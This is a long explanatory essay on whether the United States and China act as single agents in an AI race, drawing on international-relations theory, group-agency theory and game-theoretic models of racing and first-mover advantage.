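# Do nations act as single agents in AI races, and who gains from advanced AI?

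## What it means to say that a country is racing

The "AI race" is the competition to develop advanced artificial intelligence. Politicians, company executives and journalists usually describe it as a contest between the United States and China, in which whichever country develops the technology first will take most of the benefit. Other observers think the competitors are private companies, which governments mostly tax and regulate, and that the benefits will reach people in many countries whichever company is ahead. The disagreement matters for policy because a government that believes a rival state is racing has more reason to hurry, to subsidise and to keep technology from crossing the border than one that sees many foreign firms.

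### One sentence about chips

The original text of *AI Safety Newsletter #19*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, sent out in August 2023, included the sentence "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access." The chips are specialised processors used to train and run AI models. In October 2022 the US government had imposed export controls on them, which are rules on what goods, software or knowledge may go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The newsletter listed three efforts: smuggling, buying chips that fell just under the legal limit on performance, and investing in a domestic chip industry.

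Oliver Sourbut (2023), in *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, called such a sentence false and asked who this "China" was supposed to be. When a country's name is the subject of a verb, it normally means the government or the armed forces. Only the investment fits that reading, because smugglers did the smuggling and companies did the buying. A looser reading is that the government allowed or encouraged other people to act because it expects to one day take over what they acquire. Sourbut grants that this reading is coherent, but it rests on a large claim about the future that the writer would have to defend. "China" could also mean the people and organisations located there, which he thinks is closest to the facts. Or it could mean the economy as a whole, in which case the verb is wrong, because an economy of more than a billion people does not make efforts or plan.

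The newsletter's own details support his point. Nvidia, the American chip designer, had built a chip that performed just below the threshold in the American rules, and four Chinese companies (Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent) ordered $5 billion worth of it. Black-market vendors bought their chips secondhand from American purchasers, or from Nvidia through companies headquartered outside China. People on the two sides of the supposed contest were trading with each other, against the wishes of one of the governments. The newsletter had also described the United States as struggling to build chip factories, but Americans weren't acting together there either. Congress had set aside $52 billion for the industry, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in chip manufacturing, was building a plant in Arizona. When TSMC ran short of skilled labour and planned to bring in workers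 from Taiwan, the union on the site petitioned lawmakers to refuse them visas.

A contributor with the username aogara, replying for the Center for AI Safety, agreed that "China" was ambiguous and rewrote the passage. The new version names Nvidia and the US government, and omits the statement that the two countries had been competing for chips for years. Oddly, it also omits the mention of investment in a domestic chip industry, the one item on the list that the Chinese government had plainly carried out.

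That omission matters because Sourbut went beyond wording and claimed that nations were plainly not "meaningful players" in developing and deploying AI. Stephen Clare, who agreed with much of the post, thought this was probably wrong. He pointed out that American export controls might cripple Chinese AI development and that public subsidies to Chinese semiconductor companies might reach $150 billion. Governments also decide how their companies are regulated. He also cited the history of the semiconductor industry. The American military and space programmes supplied much of the early demand for semiconductors, and TSMC exists because the Taiwanese administration invited Morris Chang to found it and provided half the starting capital.

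Clare's examples show that governments have influence, some of which Sourbut had already conceded when he wrote in his original email that governments shift both the supply of chips and each party's share. They do not show that either government is steering, because a government can decide who may buy a chip without having any say in what a laboratory does with it. Even so, the phrase "not meaningful players" now seems dated. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met US officials at the White House in August 2026 to discuss regulating the most advanced models. A month later, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked the president to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government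 reviews such models.

Another defence of saying that countries race does not require governments to steer anything. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not the United States, but they pay taxes there, hire there and answer to its regulators. In a conflict, they would be assets available to Washington but not to Beijing. People who say America is ahead may mean no more than this. In a reply to Sourbut, Ben Millwood gave what he called a non-expert's instincts, adding that American companies share courts, a language and a culture, so they seem likelier to cooperate with one another than with Alibaba or Tencent. But he noted that they are also closer rivals, since Google probably gains more from Microsoft's failure than from Alibaba's.

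Much of this depends on how quickly, completely and coherently either government could take over the AI talent, models and computing power within its territory and turn them to destructive uses. Sourbut identified this question as a crux, noting that intuitions about it differ widely and that data might be hard to find. If Beijing could do this with all of those resources within weeks, "China" is a fair shorthand for an actor that could soon exist, even if nobody there has given an order yet. The shorthand is misleading if the takeover would be slow and partial.

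### Who builds the models, and with what

Private companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. The closest available count covers a wider class of "notable" models, which the research group Epoch AI selects because they advanced the state of the art, are historically significant or are heavily cited. From that list, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Companies produced 87 of the year's 95 models, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

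In these national totals, Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution based there, so a model with authors in two countries counts twice. "The United States produced 50 models" therefore refers to people and organisations located in the United States, just as Sourbut preferred to read "China" as the people and organisations located there. The leading companies are also close in performance. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek briefly matched the best American one in February 2025, and in March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7%.

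Developers need compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from the big cloud companies. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

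Public money plays different roles in American and Chinese AI. Stanford HAI estimates that the US government committed about $20.4 billion to AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investors put in $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. Private investment in China that year was only $12.4 billion, but Quartz cites an estimate that state-backed investment funds, known as government guidance funds, have channelled $184 billion to Chinese AI firms since 2000. These figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio of public to private money. They do suggest that private AI firms are more closely tied to the state in China than in the United States.

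Capabilities can spread beyond the company that developed them in at least two ways. One is publication. Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its weights or parameters. The company can keep these private and sell access to the model, or it can release them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download from the internet, then use and modify without restriction. Notable models in 2025 were most often available through a paid interface, and next most often as unrestricted open weights.

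The other way is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student picks up much of the teacher's skill at far lower cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how DeepSeek used the outputs of its large reasoning model, R1, to improve another of its models, V3. That step reportedly cost about $10,000, excluding V3's initial training. A developer can also distil a competitor's model.

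### What the race is supposed to be towards

The finish line in an AI race can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI) or artificial superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Some researchers expect only a short gap between the two, because AI systems that are good at AI research would help build successively better ones, a process called an "intelligence explosion". In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived.

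That last disagreement shows how loose the term is. A writer in Asia Times complains that Washington has organised its strategy around AGI although no one agrees on what it is. A race does need a finish line, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, remark that there is no such thing as a GDP race because GDP has none. They define the target as any AI powerful enough to give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The first to reach the target then gains the power to dominate by definition, which leaves open whether any AI that people are likely to build will meet the description.

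### The race view and the administrative-unit view

In the race view, the United States and China are the competitors, and each is a unitary actor, meaning a single decision-maker with consistent beliefs and goals. In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adopts this view for the purposes of game theory and treats the two countries as the primary players. The view also has supporters in government. Rendall and colleagues quote a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" To hold the view, it is enough to believe that a government could direct its companies once the stakes were high, that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the others, and that a rival is trying to get there first or soon will be. Supporters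 need not believe that governments run the laboratories today.

On the administrative-unit view, a state is mainly a jurisdiction that taxes, regulates and provides services. Companies, investors, agencies and individual officials make the plans, and many of them compete most fiercely with domestic rivals. Sourbut thought in 2023 that any race was between companies, mainly American and British, with little government oversight. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar judgement, that the actual race to AGI is between companies predominantly headquartered in the US. People who take this view tend to expect the gains to spread across borders through trade, copying and cheap access. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* supports that expectation, though it doesn't reduce states to jurisdictions. It likens the competition to one between technology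 platforms, where several winners coexist and success is measured by diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use across industries.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that America must win the AI race is making three claims. The first, unity, is that a state acts as one agent. The second, a prize, is that whoever is first gains a decisive advantage that later arrivals cannot easily erase. The third, national capture, is that the gains stay mostly in the country where the developer is based. People tend to accept or reject all three together, but any one could be true while the other two are false.

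Suppose a government nationalised its AI companies, pooled their chips in one programme and reached AGI first. The state would have acted as one agent. But if a foreign developer then distilled the model within a few months and published the copy's weights, the lead would be gone and users everywhere would share the gains.

Suppose instead that a private company built a system that improved itself faster than any rival could match, while politicians in its home country were still debating whether to regulate it. The company would gain an enormous prize from being first, but no state would have acted as an agent. Some writers whom Rendall and colleagues cite allow that the winner might not be a state. If the company's shareholders and customers lived all over the world, its home country might gain little beyond some tax revenue.

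National capture can also occur on its own. Two countries could each have dozens of firms, with the lead changing hands every few months and ministries pursuing conflicting policies. If trade barriers were so high that every firm sold only at home, each country would keep what its own firms produced, even though nobody had won and neither state had a coherent plan.

These claims are independent, so each needs its own evidence. The fact that five American companies own 71% of AI compute shows where the owners are headquartered, but not whether Washington could direct those chips, whether the owners' lead would last, or whether people in other countries would go without the benefits.

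## Theories of whether a state can act as one agent

People talk about states as if they were persons with beliefs, interests and plans. Most scholars of international relations do the same, and Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, found the habit in almost every school of the field. He also noticed that most of these scholars, when asked whether the persons are real, call them a useful fiction. Whether the fiction is useful depends on the theorist's purpose. Realists, who think that states compete for security because no authority stands above them, have a narrower use for it than people who talk about an AI race usually do.

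### Why realists model states as single actors

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, founded the branch of realism called neorealism with his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*. He assumed that every state is a unitary actor with one motive, the wish to survive, though he did not think this described any government. Waltz explained in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996) that he wanted to show how external conditions push states in similar positions to behave alike, even though their governments differ. To explain why two states in the same position behave differently, a theorist would have to look inside their governments. Waltz called that a theory of foreign policy and denied that he had offered one.

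Waltz took the idea from economics. In a perfectly competitive market, an economist can predict what a baker will charge without knowing anything about the baker, because bakers who charge more than the going price lose their customers and go out of business. But he thought the right comparison for states was an oligopoly, a market with only a few large firms. These firms have some freedom in how they act, and an economist can say quite a lot about what they will do, but "nothing for sure".

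This makes the theory hard to apply to AI, because the race view has only two main contestants. There has been no long series of contests in which states that misjudged a new technology disappeared and states that judged well survived. Outside pressure could still be intense if leaders believed that coming second meant subjugation, but it would then depend on the beliefs of particular people, which an analyst would have to find out.

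Waltz conceded that a theory like his can explain how states behave only when outside pressure outweighs their internal disposition, which he said "seldom happens". John Mearsheimer, another realist, thinks this concession undermines the rest of the theory. In *Reckless States and Realism*, he argues that the actions of the great powers largely determine international outcomes, so a theory that cannot predict those actions can hardly predict their results. Jackson argues in *Analyticism* that almost the whole debate over Waltz's book has been an effort to turn his deliberately spare account into a tool for predicting what particular states will do, by adding leaders' perceptions, domestic politics and other factors. Someone who cites neorealism to show that China or the United States must race is using it in a way that Waltz disclaimed.

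### Three explanations of one blockade

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, explained these events three times in *Essence of Decision* (1971), using a different model of government each time.

In the rational actor model, the analyst treats each government as one person and asks which goal would make its action sensible. The Soviet deployment in Cuba was larger than the island's defence required, so analysts inferred that Moscow wanted to close the gap between its nuclear forces and the American ones. Kennedy's options ranged from doing nothing to invading. He chose a blockade, which was firm but stopped short of violence and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. That looks like the decision of one careful person.

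Allison's organisational process model treats a government as a set of large organisations that follow routines. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out the missile sites in their standard pattern and at first did little to camouflage them, so American analysts could recognise them from the air. This is much easier to explain if the crews were building sites as they always had than if one person had planned a secret deployment. On the American side, the CIA and the air force argued over who should fly the spy plane over western Cuba, which helped delay the flight that found the missiles.

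In the governmental politics model, a government's actions result from bargaining among officials with different jobs and different things to lose. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US military chiefs wanted to attack. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, came to favour a blockade, and their side won. The outcome of such bargaining need not match what any participant first wanted.

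Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation. Allison published a revised edition with Philip Zelikow in 1999. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that the new edition fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

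Even if the criticism is right, an action can look like a single choice without being one. The missile crisis should have been an easy case for the rational actor model, since a small group of men met for days under the threat of nuclear war. If routine and bargaining mattered even there, they probably matter more in AI policy, which involves many agencies over many years. An analyst using Allison's other two models would explain a ministry's subsidy for a chip factory by looking at what that ministry subsidises every year and which officials lost the argument, rather than at what the country is trying to achieve.

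### Bargaining abroad and at home

Allison mostly studied how a government decides. Robert Putnam, another American political scientist, asked what happens when two divided governments negotiate. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) begins with the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national output. Jimmy Carter, the American president, promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Takeo Fukuda, the Japanese prime minister, pledged new efforts to reach 7% growth.

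Putnam found that in each of the three governments, a powerful minority already wanted what the foreigners were demanding but had been losing the argument at home. In Germany, officials in the chancellor's office and the economics ministry favoured a stimulus, while the finance ministry and the central bank opposed it. Schmidt privately agreed with the supporters but pretended to be reluctant until the end. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to put more pressure on the United States to cut oil imports. Although the deal looked like three countries trading concessions, it was possible because the governments were divided, which is hard to explain if each is a single actor with a single view.

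Putnam called international negotiation a two-level game. Leaders bargain with one another at one level, and at the other each needs the consent of people at home, such as legislators, agencies, unions or companies. The agreements that would get this consent make up the leader's "win-set". A deal can last only if it is in both leaders' win-sets.

Suppose two governments, A and B, negotiate a pause in training larger AI models. The people whose consent A's leader needs would accept a pause of up to six months, and those on B's side insist on at least four, so any length from four to six months could pass. If technology companies persuade A's legislators to accept no more than five months, the range shrinks to four to five months, and the deal moves towards what the companies want. A leader can therefore gain from domestic limits on what they can agree to. American negotiators, for example,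 warned Panama several times that any canal treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. But if the companies lower the limit to three months, no deal can pass, even if both leaders want one.

Putnam also distinguished two ways of breaking an agreement. Voluntary defection is cheating by a leader who could keep the agreement. Defection is involuntary when the leader intends to keep it but can't win approval at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. A theorist who models the state as one actor can't represent this and will mistake the failure for bad faith. The two kinds of defection also need different remedies, because inspections and penalties may deter cheating but don't help a leader who has lost a vote at home.

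Non-democratic governments can also need domestic consent for an international agreement. Putnam gives the example of Japan in 1930, where the military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. Consent can be informal, and in a one-party state it might have to come from the army, a ministry or provincial officials.

Putnam concluded that "the state", if it means the central decision-makers, should be a plural noun. He cited Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who began with the usual assumption of unitary actors but found that top decision-makers were divided in half of the crises they studied. The assumption had no obvious problem in the other half. Putnam's two-level model doesn't fit everywhere either. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, used archival research on those talks to challenge Putnam's picture of leaders who must answer to constituencies at home.

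### States as representatives, and states as jurisdictions

Putnam's leaders have to satisfy domestic groups, but they are still actors themselves. Andrew Moravcsik gives those groups a larger role in *Taking Preferences Seriously*. He argues that the basic actors in world politics are individuals and private groups, and that the state is "not an actor but a representative institution" that their coalitions capture and recapture. Every government represents some people more fully than others. At the extreme, it might represent only a narrow class of bureaucrats or a single tyrant.

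Moravcsik distinguishes preferences from strategies. A preference is a ranking of final outcomes that comes from the groups a government represents. A strategy is a means to those outcomes and can change in response to what other states do. If a government raises military spending because a rival has built up its forces, its strategy has changed but its preferences have not. If it raises spending because a new ruling elite wants more territory, its preferences have changed. The increase alone doesn't show which of these happened. Public spending on AI is ambiguous in the same way, because officials may be responding to a rival's progress or may have given in to companies that want the money.

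On the administrative-unit view, which goes further than Moravcsik's, the people in a territory want different things, so there is no national interest for a government to pursue. Each new coalition revises the taxes and rules to suit its supporters. The knowledge needed to build a frontier model belongs to companies and their staff, who can take some of their work elsewhere if the rules don't suit them. (Moravcsik also counts emigration and the transfer of assets among the constraints on governments.) Saying that the country wants to win therefore adds nothing to an account of the rules, who lobbied for them and how companies respond.

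Few theorists, if any, defend all of this in print. Moravcsik comes close, but he holds that officials act purposively abroad for the groups they represent, and he accepts that they often coordinate closely in traditional areas of foreign policy. Robert Gilpin wrote that "the state does not really exist" (quoted by Wendt), but he was a realist who still theorised about states. On AI, Sourbut comes about as close as anyone, though he too accepts that governments have some influence.

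Few people defend the view that a state is only a jurisdiction that taxes and regulates, perhaps for good reason. A state also has an army, a police force and emergency powers, which such a jurisdiction would not need. The view is most convincing as a description of ordinary times, when nobody uses those powers on AI companies, but it doesn't help predict what would happen if somebody did.

### Can a group have a mind of its own?

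Wendt takes nearly the opposite position and argues that states are real persons, at least in the sense that they have intentions. His main argument borrows from the philosophy of science. Nobody sees an atom directly, but theories that assume atoms work so well that their success would be a miracle if atoms did not exist. Wendt says theories that treat states as persons also work well, so states are probably real persons too. He does not claim that states are conscious. He thinks that if everything is ultimately physical, a state can at most be a superorganism, like a beehive.

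The weak point is the premise that these theories work well. Waltz thought outside pressure seldom dominates, and Snyder and Diesing found they could predict the outcomes of crises significantly better once they understood the bargaining inside each government. The fiction that a state is a single agent may have lasted because it is convenient. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, raises a more practical doubt about whether any state is ever the perfect corporate agent he describes.

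Wendt distinguishes a legal person, which has rights and obligations, from a psychological person, which has mental attributes such as beliefs and goals. A state can be a legal person just because other states recognise it. So a country's single seat at the United Nations and single signature on a treaty don't show that it has a single plan for AI.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as something that has beliefs about the world, has goals, and acts on its beliefs to achieve its goals. It must do this consistently enough for its beliefs and goals to explain its behaviour, but it need not be conscious. A well-run company or court can meet this definition, though a crowd usually does not. Whether a group meets it depends on the procedure the group uses to turn its members' opinions into its own.

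Majority voting, the obvious procedure, can fail badly. Suppose a government's three ministries vote on whether to restrict chip exports. All three agree that the government should impose controls if and only if the rival is racing and the controls would slow it.

| | The rival is racing | Chip controls would slow it | Impose controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade ministry | Yes | No | No |
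| Foreign ministry | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each ministry is consistent. The trade ministry opposes controls because it thinks they would not work, and the foreign ministry opposes them because it sees no race. But the government as a whole refuses to impose controls even though it believes that the rival is racing, that controls would slow it, and that these two facts would justify controls. This is known as the discursive dilemma. An outsider could not explain the refusal by the government's stated beliefs, so the government isn't behaving as an agent on this issue.

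List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. For connected propositions like the three above, no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts every consistent combination of members' opinions, gives all members equal weight, and settles each proposition by the votes on that proposition alone, using the same rule for every proposition. To guarantee consistency, a government must therefore relax at least one of these conditions or leave some propositions undecided.

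The state could have its ministries vote only on the two premises and let the conclusion follow. In this case it would impose controls, although two of the three ministries oppose them. This procedure also gives ministries a reason to misreport their views. The trade ministry believes that the rival is racing but opposes controls. If it votes "no" on whether the rival is racing, that premise fails by two votes to one and the state does not impose controls.

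Voting only on the conclusion avoids the contradiction and results in no controls, but it leaves the government with no official view on whether the rival is racing. When the next question comes up, such as whether to subsidise domestic laboratories, the government has to consider the rival's behaviour again and may act on the opposite assumption.

The ministries could also take the questions in order and let earlier answers bind later ones, but then whoever sets the order can choose the result. If they settle the premises first, they end up with controls. If they first agree that the rival is racing and then reject controls, they must conclude that controls would not slow the rival, which two of the three ministries think is false.

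Requiring more than two-thirds support for any position would also prevent the contradiction. With three ministries, that means unanimity, which would leave the government in this example with no position on anything. The simplest solution is to let one person decide. A president or party leader can be as consistent as any individual, but the government loses the check that the ministries' knowledge provides, and its goals may change when the leader does.

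So a state can be a group agent even when its members disagree. It needs a procedure for keeping its positions consistent, and officials who follow the result even when they voted against it. This also answers part of the administrative-unit view. If the government in the example above votes on each premise, it will impose controls that most of its ministries oppose, and an observer who counted the ministries in favour would predict the wrong policy.

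### Does it matter, if states behave as if they were united?

A defender of the unitary model can accept that governments are divided but argue that, from the outside, a divided government still behaves as if it were one agent. This argument has some merit. Moravcsik, who criticises the unitary assumption, notes that formal theorists, including Christopher Achen, have identified specific conditions under which analysts can safely treat a divided state as unitary and rational.

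Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, show how a company can be treated as a single decision-maker. They start with what each member wants, calculate how likely each is to approve a given project, and combine those probabilities according to the company's decision rule. They then find the preferences that would lead a single decision-maker to behave the same way. Such preferences exist, but they are generally not the average of the members' preferences. Suppose two managers each have a 50% chance of approving a project and decide independently. If both must agree, the company will approve it 25% of the time and look cautious. If either can approve it alone, the company will approve it 75% of the time and look reckless, even though the managers' preferences haven't changed.

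Csaszar and Eklund did not study governments, but their logic should apply to a state as long as its decision rule stays fixed. That condition is hard for a state to meet because export licences, research budgets and treaties usually go through different offices under different rules. Someone who has worked out the "preferences" behind a state's export policy may therefore know little about how it will treat a treaty. What looks like national ambition could also be the effect of a rule that lets any one agency go ahead without the others.

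Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman rely on an "as if" argument about AI in their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds, for which they suggest policies. They admit that China may lack a coherent national plan and that its institutions may act differently from one another, but they write that at the level of the whole system, its behaviour "will still approximate either racing or not racing".

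Treating a state as one agent is good enough for some purposes. An American official who wants to know how soon a Chinese model will match the best American one can add up the chips, money and talent at work in China, regardless of whether Beijing is directing them or a dozen companies are competing.

Whether China can act as one agent matters a great deal for predicting how it would respond to something new. In the scenario where China is not racing and catching up is hard, Sullivan and Feldman expect it to "flip into racing mode overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. A dozen companies would change course that quickly only if someone could make them. Sullivan and Feldman also discuss an agreement between Beijing and Washington to limit development, which they think would be fragile because of distrust, the difficulty of verification and the gains from cheating. In raising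 these worries, they treat each country as a unitary actor. Putnam would add that a leader might sign in good faith and be unable to deliver.

They do allow for a middle course, and suggest that policymakers assign probabilities to the possibilities in between. This deals with uncertainty about which strategy China has, but not with the case where China has no single strategy because several companies are pushing for the frontier while ministries promote the use of existing models. An analyst could then conclude that China is racing by looking at the companies, or that it isn't by looking at the ministries. If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, the first conclusion might lead Washington to consider a new Manhattan Project, while the second would allow a more measured pace.

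They describe the United States differently. They point out that the US government doesn't own the leading laboratories or decide what they build, and that it cannot set production targets or direct investment as the Chinese government can. Some American companies would prefer to build and run the infrastructure for large training runs overseas. The contrast may be accurate, but it needs evidence, because people have long found it easier to see divisions at home than in a rival. Putnam criticised a Cold War model by Robert Axelrod on similar grounds, because it assumed that the American president cared about his popularity with voters while the Soviet leadership faced no domestic constraint.

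### Signs of unity

If unity is a matter of degree and can differ between policy areas, the useful question is what an observer would see if a state were acting as one agent on AI.

One sign that a state acts as a single agent is that its goals stay the same when its leaders change. A change of policy is not always a change of goal, a distinction Moravcsik makes. A government that tightens chip controls whenever a rival's models improve and relaxes them whenever the rival falls behind may have had one goal throughout. If it relaxes them because a chip company has found an ally in the cabinet, different interests have probably captured the policy. Speeches are poor evidence of whether a goal is stable, since leaders can say for decades that their country must lead in technology while the budget goes elsewhere. The sacrifices a government makes for the goal are better evidence.

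Another sign that a state acts as one agent is that its agencies do not undo each other's acts. Agencies can argue before a decision and still act as one, and List and Pettit's procedures exist to settle such arguments. The state looks less unified if one agency bans a sale that another licenses, or if one ministry subsidises data centres while another denies them electricity. However, an apparent contradiction can be part of a plan, for example when a government lets a sale through in return for a concession. To tell the difference, an observer would ask whether the same officials approved both steps in advance, and how long the contradiction lasted once someone with authority over both agencies knew about it.

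The remaining sign is power to redirect firms. A company that dropped a profitable project, or handed over its chips and staff, because officials told it to would be stronger evidence of this power than a subsidy or a ban. A subsidy for something a company already planned to do shows very little. A ban doesn't show that a government could run an AI programme, since stopping a company from selling a chip takes much less knowledge and cooperation than making it train a particular model. A government that needs three years of lawsuits to get its way has some power over its companies, but it could not take over their computing power and talent within weeks.

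## Models of an AI race and of the advantage of being first

Game theorists who model an AI race usually take the competitors as given. They specify what each one wants and knows, then work out what it would do if all the others reasoned in the same way. The same algebra applies whether the competitors are countries, companies or laboratories, but the numbers used can be very different because a country and a company stand to gain and lose different things.

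### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later papers start from, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A weaker team can therefore beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions.

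A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival builds a successful AI, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each know both teams' capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − Δ. The follower's AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

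For example, let µ be 1, the leader's capability 0.7 and the follower's 0.5. The gap is 0.2. If enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.1, the leader chooses complete safety.

To find the overall risk, we average over all the gaps that could occur. When µ is 1, a gap of Δ between two teams has a probability density of 2(1 − Δ), so close races are more common than lopsided ones. The chance of disaster, 1 − Δ/e, counts only for gaps smaller than e. The average comes to e − e²/3, which is 67% when enmity is 1 and 9.7% when it is 0.1. The same method gives the risk for five teams:

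| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 22% |

These figures assume that precautions slow a team down a lot. If µ is 4, the gaps between teams are typically four times as wide while precautions slow a team down by the same amount, and two teams with an enmity of 1 face a risk of only 23%.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the risk. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, two teams with an enmity of 1 both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50% instead of 67%. A leader who knows that the follower is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Without this information, teams can only weigh the extra risk against an average chance of winning.

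### What enmity assumes

A team can have high enmity without hating its rivals, simply because it expects to get nothing if another team wins. If a country's patients, workers and companies would receive nine-tenths of the benefit of advanced AI no matter which country built it, a government that cared only about those benefits would have an enmity of 0.1. A country that expected the winner to conquer it would have an enmity of 1 or more. The difference between a 9.7% and a 67% chance of disaster therefore comes entirely from an assumption about who gains. Anyone who uses the 67% figure to show that a race between countries is dangerous has already assumed that the winner keeps the gains.

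Other models make the same assumption in other places. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first country or company to deploy AGI gets a fraction 1 − S of its value, where S is the market share of whoever comes second. It sets S at about zero because it treats the contest as winner-takes-all. If copying and cheap access left the second developer with half the market, the first would get only half as much.

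*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive "rivalry coefficient". It concludes that countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Because the formula counts capability but not safety, a country that paused would lose security even if ψ were zero and its rival's capability didn't affect its security.

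*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies Armstrong and colleagues' model to firms, points out that a disaster in the model hurts everyone equally. This assumption is reasonable for human extinction, but it fits badly if the disaster is a failed product or a cyberattack, where a firm might lose its investment while strangers bear most of the harm.

### The case for racing

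People who argue that being first is worth a great risk usually describe how a small lead could become permanent, rather than starting from these equations. Such a lead would end in a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz writes in *Counter considerations on AI arms races* that the argument became prominent only in 2024, through the essays *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to build superintelligence first.

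The argument begins with AI that speeds up AI research, a process that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls an "intelligence recursion". (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

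The next step in the argument is that the lead grows. Suppose one developer automates its research six months before its nearest rival and then progresses ten times as fast. By the time the rival automates too, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival stays six months behind, but those six months now equal five years of progress at the old pace. The gap keeps growing if each generation of AI speeds up the next, and closes if progress slows because the easy improvements run out.

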